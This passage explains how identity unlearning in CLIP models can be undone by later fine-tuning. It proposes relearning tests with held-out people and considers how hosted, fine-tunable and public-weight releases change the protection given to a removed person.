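A company that edits the image encoder would probably want to repair the damage to face recognition by training on captioned photos of other people. This training might also teach the encoder to distinguish the removed people again. After SLUG, the model regained its ability to name the removed people along with its general ability to name faces, so the company should check for the same effect after any repair.

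A direct test would remove 64 people from a CLIP model, train the edited model further on captioned photos of ten of them, and run the identity inference attack on the other 54. The control would be a CLIP model that had never seen any of the 64 and was given the same further training.

Another inference is that the relearning test is unnecessary if the company edited only the text encoder of a public CLIP model, because anyone can still match Nora's photo to her name with the original text encoder. If that encoder was never public, an outsider would have to reverse the edit or train a replacement, and the replacement could learn her name only from data that include it.

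### Released weights and hosted models

Outsiders who use a model only through a company's website or API can send it photos, questions and hints but normally can't retrain it or swap its encoders. Tests based on questions therefore cover most of what they can do. The company's own staff can do more, especially if they can access a stored copy of the unedited model, so Nora's protection also depends on who can open those files.

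Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune the hosted model on their own data. The UNDIAL result suggests that a customer could partly restore a removed person this way by accident. The company can limit this risk by testing each fine-tuned version before making it available.

Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, average its features or combine parts of it with parts of the original. The company can't see this or withdraw the copies, so it must run a relearning test with held-out people before it releases an edited model. If the unedited version is already public, an edit that passes the test protects Nora only from people who use the new version.
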